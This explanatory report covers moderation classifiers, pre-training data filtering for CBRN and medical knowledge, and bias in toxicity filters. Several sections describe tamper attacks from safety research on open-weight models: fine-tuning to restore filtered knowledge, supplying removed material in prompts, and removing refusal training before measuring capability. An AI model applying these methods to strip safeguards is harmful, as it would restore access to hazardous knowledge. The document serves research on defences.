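# Using moderation classifiers across the model lifecycle: filtering pre-training data, labelling outputs and mining production traffic

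## What does a moderation classifier do, and where in a model's life can it be used?

A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for one or more kinds of harmful content, such as threats, sexual material involving children or encouragement of self-harm. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how large social media platforms use such scores to sort posts, with software acting on the clear cases and passing the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Companies that build chatbots use classifiers in a similar way, to check what users type and what the chatbot answers, and their products block whatever scores too high.

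Besides blocking content, a developer can use a classifier's score to drop documents from the text a model learns from, to reward or penalise the model's answers during training, or to pick out live conversations that people will use to build the next classifier.

Those uses fall at different points in a language model's life. In pre-training, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant by training it on example answers and then, usually, applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In deployment, people use the finished model, and their prompts and its responses make up the production traffic.

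### From text to score to decision

The classifier's input may be a document, a prompt, a response or a whole exchange. The choice matters because some responses, such as "Yes, about twice that much", can't be judged without the question that came before them.

A moderation classifier's output depends on decisions people make before training it. They write a content policy, the rules on what counts as harmful, and divide it into a taxonomy, the list of categories the classifier has to recognise. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's early moderation system, whose taxonomy has five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), some of them subdivided by severity. The classifier returns eight scores, one for each broad category and one for each of the three most severe subcategories.

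OpenAI's public moderation service now scores content from 0 to 1 in each of thirteen categories. The company's developer guide, *Moderation*, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The service flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence. Turning a score into a flag requires a threshold, the score above which content counts as harmful. The score expresses confidence that the content belongs to the category, not how severe the content is, so an unmistakable but petty insult can score higher than a veiled death threat.

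OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. One reason is that a refusal of a harmful request can itself trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful subject. OpenAI also warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers may have to recalibrate rules based on particular scores.

### Why rare harms make for poor precision

Three numbers describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the harm is in the data.

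Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled in 2022, or 400 per million. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a million prompts, it would catch 360 of the 400 self-harm cases and wrongly flag 9,996 of the 999,600 harmless prompts. Of the 10,356 flagged prompts, 360 would be real cases, a precision of about 3.5%.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

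$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same classifier would have a precision near 99%, though the classifier itself is no better. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic unless the benchmark and the traffic have similar base rates. Plain accuracy is even more misleading, since a program that never flags anything would be correct on 99.96% of those million prompts. Markov and colleagues found the same problem when they audited their human labellers, and stopped using simple agreement as a measure of quality.

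Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. For example, if a stricter setting cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 70%, precision rises to about 22%, but the classifier misses 120 cases of self-harm instead of 40.

A precision of 3.5% is probably too low for blocking, because some ten thousand people would be refused without cause, but it is rather good for choosing which conversations a person should read and label. A labeller who reads prompts at random finds one case of self-harm in every 2,500, while one who reads only flagged prompts finds one in about 29.

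### Four designs

The oldest design still in use is a classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples. Markov and colleagues took a small GPT model, replaced the layer that predicts the next word with eight output units, one per category, and trained it on texts labelled by humans. This kind of classifier runs quickly and takes little compute, but it is never given the content policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model has to infer the rules from what the labelled examples have in common, and it can infer the wrong ones. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants." were hateful, and OpenAI's classifier sometimes scored the phrase alone as hate. Changing the rules requires relabelling data and retraining the classifier.

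This design's accuracy also varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the company's current classifier scores 0.95 for sexual content and 0.64 for threatening harassment. These scores average precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1.

A guard model is a moderation classifier built from a language model to judge prompts, responses or both. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known families. Guard models overlap with fine-tuned classifiers, since OpenAI's early system also began as a GPT model, but a typical guard model can still generate text and gives its verdict that way. Its speed therefore depends a good deal on how much text it generates. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), generates about three tokens (word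 fragments) and takes 29 milliseconds, while Roblox Guard, another guard model, generates about 54 tokens and takes 244 milliseconds.

Many guard models learn a fixed taxonomy in training, which *LPG* (2026) argues suits real products less and less. Some newer models take the policy as part of the input. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model, CoPE, on identical texts under contradictory policies, so that the same post counted as a violation under one and as acceptable under another. To get both right, the model has to apply the policy it is given rather than rely on a general sense of what hate speech looks like. CoPE returns a single token in under 200 milliseconds. On the team's own self-harm test it reached 83% precision and 93% recall, against 65% and 84% for Llama Guard 3. That test somewhat favours CoPE, because the team produced its labels with the same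 method as the training labels. On Ethos, an outside benchmark for hate speech, CoPE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84%, against 83% for Llama Guard 3.

Long rulebooks remain harder. With 51 to 100 rules in the input, the 8-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) got 88% of its verdicts right but identified the exact set of broken rules only 77% of the time.

The third design is a reasoning model that reads the content policy at run time. In October 2025, OpenAI released two of these for anyone to download, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons in writing about whether the text breaks the policy before it gives a conclusion. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or still changing, the domain is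 too subtle for a small classifier, labelled examples are scarce, or a good explanation matters more than speed.

OpenAI states two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform it, particularly on complex risks. Second, it needs so much time and compute that running it on all of a platform's content is difficult. OpenAI addresses the second problem in its own systems with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious cases to Safety Reasoner, the internal tool from which gpt-oss-safeguard derives. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

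Accuracy can also be low. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model receives several policies at once and is marked correct only if it judges the text correctly under all of them. The larger version scored 46%, and GPT-5-thinking, OpenAI's general reasoning model, scored 43%.

Making a policy easy to edit also shifts the difficulty to writing it precisely, since a reasoning model will apply a vague policy vaguely. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which presents ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, explains that even experienced teams often struggle to turn a broad safety goal into precise rules.

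The last design, the probe, is a very small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. If the model is already running to answer a user, getting the activations takes no extra computation, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. A probe can score a response at every token as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages those scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single stray high score doesn't count as harm.

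Anthropic says that its first classifiers for live traffic increased compute use by 23.7%, and that the two-stage redesign in *Constitutional Classifiers++* cut the increase to about 1%. Google has added probes to production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

However, probe accuracy varies between datasets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), small probes on one model reached an F1 of 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. Probes also need new labelled examples when the rules change, although training them is quick. They add little computation when a model is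 already processing the text, but probing a web page in a training corpus requires running the page through a language model first.

### One classifier at several stages

In the "Broader Impacts" section of a paper that OpenAI first released in 2022, Markov and colleagues call moderation classifiers a key tool "at every stage of the model development and deployment process". The uses they list include filtering large datasets, evaluating language models, and policing inputs and outputs. They also warn that every classifier rests on assumptions that may make it unsuitable for some uses, and ask for testing in each one. The paper describes how OpenAI used its then-current classifier's scores to choose production data for labelling, so at least two of the uses were already in practice by then.

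A fuller account came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, distinguish "online" filtering, which happens while a user waits, from "offline" filtering during pre-training, fine-tuning or evaluation. An offline classifier, they say, can clean fine-tuning data, find adversarial prompts in user logs to build new training and test sets, and search a model's output logs for problems. The main difference they see is latency, since an offline filter can be slower and better than one that has to respond live. They suggest using different classifiers for the two, a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard online and a 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma offline, partly because a classifier that misses something in production will miss it in the development pipeline too.

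The three uses other than live blocking differ in more than speed:

| | Filtering pre-training data | Labelling outputs in post-training | Mining production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier scores | Documents in a corpus | Responses, usually with their prompts | Prompts, responses and whole conversations |
| Who acts on the score | The team that assembles the corpus | The training algorithm, with no person in between | The people who choose what to label next |
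| Cost of a false alarm | The model loses harmless and perhaps useful text | The model learns to refuse harmless requests | A labeller wastes some time |
| Cost of a miss | The model learns from harmful text | The model learns that a harmful answer is acceptable | The next classifier never trains on that case |
| Affordable compute per item | Very little | Moderate, since generating the response already costs something | Little for the first pass, much more for the few items it flags |

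A single threshold is unlikely to suit all three columns. A threshold that gives 3.5% precision, as in the self-harm example, is fine for finding conversations to label. Using the same threshold to penalise answers in post-training could do serious damage, because nearly every penalty would fall on a harmless answer.

Latency also matters for pre-training filtering (the bottom row), even though no user is waiting, because the filter has to get through the whole corpus. At Llama Guard 3's 29 milliseconds per item, one machine working on one document at a time would take about eleven months to filter a billion documents. At Roblox Guard's 244 milliseconds, it would take nearly eight years. Documents are often longer than chat messages, so the actual times could be longer. A developer can finish in days by splitting the work across many machines, but still has to pay for all the computing time.

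## How does a classifier filter pre-training data, and how much harmful knowledge does that remove?

A pre-training filter removes documents from the corpus before training, in the hope that the model never acquires the harmful knowledge in them. By contrast, blocking a message or training a model to refuse leaves harmful knowledge in the model, and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the safeguards) can still bring it out.

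### From a definition to a pair of models

A team first has to decide what the model shouldn't know. Researchers can't safely publish real weapons knowledge, so much of the open work uses a stand-in. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out what it calls biothreat proxy knowledge and measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Experts wrote the test's questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. The models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) were too small to show any dangerous skill, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

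The classifier then needs labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues had 198,184 documents, among them papers experts had labelled as proxy material, ordinary biology papers, and general text a language model had labelled. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write some (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025).

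Next, the classifier scores every document. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, that meant over 400 million documents, according to a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that ran the project with the UK AI Security Institute. The team also has to choose a filtering threshold, weighing the useful science it would lose against the hazardous text it would let through. With enough compute, a team can train models at several thresholds and compare them, as Chen and colleagues did.

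Removing text also shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger initial pool so that it held as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the data so that their filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. In one version, they also replaced removed text with scientific documents that had looked suspicious at first but that the classifier had cleared. Without such replacements, a filter for biology also lowers the share of science in the corpus.

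The team can then train two otherwise identical models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and give both the same tests. Some tests measure the knowledge the filter should have removed, and others measure the models' other abilities. The most informative of these other tests covers the harmless subject closest to the target, such as ordinary biology when the target is bioweapons, because an overly broad filter will reduce performance there first.

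### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about CBRN weapons. They tried six classification methods, some of them variants of one another:

- They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled harmful and harmless text.
- They gave a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written rules about CBRN content and asked it to flag violations. A second version of the rules concentrated on a different aspect of CBRN.
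- They made a "canary" model specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the canary predicted a document's words much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably contained similar material.
- They trained fastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words with no real grasp of context.
- They compiled a list of worrying names and measured how densely each document used them.

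To compare the methods, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and had a version of the same model without refusal training write harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified these documents best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model for the main scan. The small classifier worked best on its own. When the team added the prompted classifier as a second step, models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on CBRN questions than models trained with no filter, which was unexpected given the F1 scores. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most of the documents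 that used them.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch. Real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, and the boundary of harm may be too subtle to describe in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. Another possible reason is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test documents it classified, and its own tidy answers may have been unusually easy for it to classify. A team that relied on F1 alone would have added the prompted classifier and ended up with a worse filter.

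A high F1 is even less reassuring when harmful documents are rare. Suppose one document in a thousand contains CBRN information, and a classifier flags 94% of those and 6% of the rest. On a test set that is half harmful, its F1 would be 0.94. In a million web documents, it would flag 940 harmful ones and 59,940 harmless ones, so more than 98% of what it removed would be harmless. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their filter had flagged and found the CBRN information they were looking for, which suggests that their filter was much more precise than this.

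The headline result is that the filter cut harmful capability by 33%. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Measured from the guessing level, the filtered model kept this much of the original ability:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filter therefore removed 2.9 of 8.7 points, or a third. That is only about three more wrong answers in every hundred questions. The unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to remove, and the filtered model still did better than guessing.

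The drop is probably real, since each score has a margin of only 0.4 points, but its size is less certain. If those margins are standard errors, the reduction is 33%, give or take about 5 or 6 percentage points. That figure also comes from only one of several thresholds. At that threshold, the team found no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary science, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. When the team filtered too aggressively, performance on chemistry and biology fell most.

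### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues were concerned instead with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A user who runs such a model can switch off any classifier around it and undo refusal training with a little fine-tuning. Existing safeguards of that sort usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The team wanted to know whether teaching a model knowledge it had never learned would be harder than recovering knowledge that had only been suppressed.

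The pipeline began with a list of about 6,000 key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 papers on the target topics. Any document containing at least two of the terms went to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small text model ModernBERT-Large, which judged whether the document as a whole was about the target topics. Searching for words takes almost no compute, and it showed that 91.58% of the pre-training documents didn't need the classifier. Running the classifier on the rest took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

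The word list accounted for more of the filtering than this description suggests. The models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialist material. For both main filtered models, the web text excluded every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total, regardless of how the classifier would have rated it. For the final 50 billion tokens, the "strong" filter again used only the word list and removed 9.36% of documents. The "weak" filter used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents and removed 4.96%. The results are therefore at least as much evidence that crude over-removal works as that good classification does.

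EleutherAI reports that the weak filter lowered WMDP-Bio scores to close to chance without a notable loss of unrelated knowledge, while the strong filter lowered them a bit further but slightly hurt general knowledge. The group thinks removing too little is a more common mistake than removing too much.

The team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version of the test they made the model judge each answer separately. Anthropic's experiment also used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, so some of those 8.7 points may have come from using clues in the answer options rather than from knowledge of weapons.

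O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on the papers from which the questions came, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking, a strong post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, failed early. It failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The team estimated that filtering resisted tampering more than ten times as well as the post-training methods.

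The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and the team concedes that someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They consider getting the data a bigger obstacle than computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and collecting truly hazardous text would presumably be harder. This argument is weaker for an attacker who already has good data.

Filtering failed most clearly when the team supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. A model that can search the web may therefore find the information its developer removed from the training data. Circuit breaking did help, because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic wherever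 the information comes from, but attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence the team tried.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that this is less of a concern because a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. That seems right for a single easily found fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can assemble and explain scattered material that the person couldn't follow alone.

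### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or drops a whole page, but an otherwise harmless page can contain a fragment that teaches a model what the filter is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from quotations scattered through its English training pages. To remove every such quotation, a document filter would have to discard a great deal of English.

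Rathi and Radford classified individual tokens instead. In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each token and training corrects its errors. Their gentler method, loss masking, skips this correction for medical tokens but still lets the model read them as context. Their stricter method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling pages, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security. The two researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into features that people can describe in words. They kept 600 features with medical descriptions, labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens to catch phrases such as "insert the catheter". Labelling a whole corpus this way would have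 taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter model.

Rathi and Radford's token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on test documents, while their document classifier reached 0.941. They trained models of 521 million parameters on corpora filtered at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. When both methods reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance on biology less. The classifier with the lower F1 again made the better filter, though the two scores come from different tasks.

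In models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, token removal and document filtering both became more effective as the models got larger, and the gap between them grew. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

A model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate gap in loss corresponds to a very large ratio in compute, such as the 7,000-fold slowdown. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 10%, for example, a 7,000-fold gap would correspond to a loss about one and a half times as high. The slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the model has 7,000 times less knowledge, or that an attacker must spend 7,000 times more.

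Still, filtering affected exam scores as well as loss. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while token filtering lowered scores slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble distinguishing the two kinds of question and refused both at similar rates.

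Coarse labels harm the method less than random errors do. When the pair deliberately flipped a share of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold, which removed nearly all the medical text but also a lot of harmless text. A large model could still learn other subjects from what remained, though it performed somewhat worse in all areas. In contrast, a token classifier trained only on labels for whole sentences or documents made a filter almost as good as one trained on token labels. Token classifiers could also outperform a weaker classifier that had supplied their labels, which document classifiers failed to do.

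### How quickly can further training restore the knowledge?

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) of the Swiss university EPFL repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about a billion parameters. They removed the most medical fifth of the corpus, then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also tested a method they call suppression, in which every 50 ordinary training steps are followed by one reversed step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

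The table below gives the results for the largest models tested. The first two columns of numbers show how much harder filtering made it for the model to predict the correct answers to exam questions.

| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
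| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

By this measure, an attacker could undo document filtering with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. These models had trained on some 20 billion tokens, 200,000 times as many. Suppression raised the requirement to 2 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the amount used in pre-training.

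This seems to conflict with Deep Ignorance, in which filtered models resisted relearning for 300 million tokens. The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a model could predict the next word of a medical paper, which depends heavily on vocabulary and style that a model learns quickly. O'Brien and colleagues measured how soon a model could answer questions about the content. Their models were also larger, and their subject was narrower. Rathi and Radford, who also measured how well models predicted medical papers, found that at 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

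As well as removing documents, O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing in some that taught false biology. This didn't work and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject. Glarou and Jaggi's reversed training steps look more promising, though nobody has shown that they work for real weapons knowledge or in a model of commercial size.

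The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes data filtering as one of the most durable defences now available for open-weight models, but warns against relying on it alone. That description seems fair as a comparison with other safeguards, but it doesn't mean the protection is permanent.

### What developers say they filter

Companies publish little about how they filter pre-training data. EleutherAI observed in 2025 that those that mention filtering do not describe their methods, how much they remove, or how filtering affects what the model can do.

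OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models, in August 2025. Because the models are open-weight, the company couldn't rely on classifiers around the finished product. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. A later section repeats this without adding detail.

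In a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this mattered, they compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't hide their knowledge. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, and they write that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

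This comparison gives reason to doubt that OpenAI's filtering changed measured biology skills, but it is weaker evidence than a paired experiment because the two models differ in more than their data. It also mainly tests the halving of the biology datasets. Isolating the effect of the CBRN filter would require a version of gpt-oss trained without it. Halving a dataset may have very little effect, since a fact in a dropped paper often also appears in one that was kept. Wallace and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, which is that if the extra biology text made so little difference, an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it.

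More than a year later, developers were not disclosing much more. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company filtered personal data and sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of the corpus, and says it plans to add filters tailored to individual harms. It reports none aimed at weapons knowledge. Beam answered 52% of the text questions correctly on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and tied for third among 13 open models. Reflection AI argues that the release adds little risk because comparable open models already exist. If that is right, a filter in one model also does little for overall safety while competing models are trained without one.

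Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure form for Claude Opus 5, has one general sentence on removing illegal content through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". It doesn't mention CBRN. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, can be more specific because the data they want to remove is easier to define. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, and that ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins.

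### Can a filter separate dangerous science from ordinary science?

The main objection to filtering out CBRN knowledge is that much of it is dual-use. A vaccine researcher and a weapons maker need some of the same virology. If the dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary science, a narrow filter will leave enough behind for a capable model to work out the rest, and a broad one will make the model worse at medicine and biology.

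Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology first. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, document filtering lowered performance on biology questions about a third as much as on medical ones, and the ratio was almost the same for token filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, which is a problem if the aim is to remove only a small, dangerous part of biology. Rathi and Radford acknowledge the more basic problem that their classifier finds text about a subject, while the text that gives a model an ability may look different. They also warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Nobody has published a paired test at the scale of today's leading models.

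One reply is that the overlap is partial. In these experiments, the damage to biology was much smaller than the damage to medicine. Suppression reduced it to about a seventh of the damage to medicine, so the ratio isn't fixed. O'Brien and colleagues also removed most of the proxy knowledge with little damage elsewhere. But medicine and proxy questions are easier targets than weapons knowledge, because the researchers could choose the boundaries of both.

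Developers could also limit who loses the filtered knowledge by giving the public a filtered model and vetted scientists a full one. Rathi and Radford found that most of the filter's effect comes early in training, so a developer could add the removed material later without starting again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the removed material. Filtered models can still use such material when it is supplied to them. That ability makes filtering less effective against misuse, but it would help these users. Both arrangements require the developer to control access, so they suit closed models far better than open ones.

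Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered corpus produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio developed an alternative that adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology neurons are updated. Deleting those neurons after training removed the ability about as well as filtering did, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One training run with four subjects gave 16 possible combinations of subjects to keep or remove. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and it measured the effect by how well the models predicted text rather than by what they could do. It also says that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate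 them cleanly.

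## What does a pre-training filter remove by mistake, and can filtering backfire?

A filter for weapons knowledge detects a subject, such as anthrax, which doesn't depend on who wrote the document, but filters for toxic, hateful or sexual text must handle words whose meaning depends on the speaker and the setting. A slur can be an attack, a quotation in a court report or a joke among friends from the group it names. A filter based only on the words will remove some harmless documents, and these mistakes affect some groups of people more than others.

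### The 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran seven moderation tools over the same web text. Four were pre-training filters. Two are word lists: HateBase, which contains slurs and related phrases, and the Shutterstock list, which contains mostly sexual words. The other two filters are a classifier that comes with Dolma, an open training corpus, and HateBERT, a small language model with extra training on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The other three tools were guard models with 8 billion parameters each. These were Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which was released with a research benchmark.

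The text came from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team picked out sentences that mentioned a gender, a nationality or a person listed in the public database Wikidata.

The tools often disagreed. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 with each other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Shutterstock list, a plain list of sexual words, scored about 0.50 with both, which was higher than a third guard model, Llama Guard, at 0.34 and 0.30.

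The filters and guard models disagree partly because they use different taxonomies. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guard model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters look for. But MD-Judge put 2,948 of the 257,210 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which three of the filters are meant to cover.

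The next table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that a tool flagged. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

| Tool | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| HateBase list | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
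| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |

These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they aren't removal rates for the web as a whole. If most of a group's flagged sentences contain sexual words, the Shutterstock list will have a high rate for that group even if filters flag few of its sentences overall.

The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Most of the Central America sentences probably came from pornographic pages or escort advertisements that mention a nationality, so the tools may have been reacting to the sexual content. The audit doesn't separate the effect of that content from the effect of the nationality.

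Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove the document each came from. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. These percentages aren't error rates either, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed, and asked the students to weigh the harm of removing a document against the harm of keeping it. The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, ahead of political viewpoints and the representation of a group. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how doctors scrape and examine a wart, and one student objected that people with the condition would lose health information.

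### How harmless text gets removed

The Shutterstock list has the longest record of the seven tools. Its makers wanted to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Google researchers then used it to clean C4, a web corpus they used to train the T5 language model. They removed every document that contained any listed word.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the rest, because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. They also grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law and politics.

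The list was especially likely to remove documents containing words for sexual orientations. In a hand-checked sample of removed documents, most of those that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were the sexual or offensive text the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

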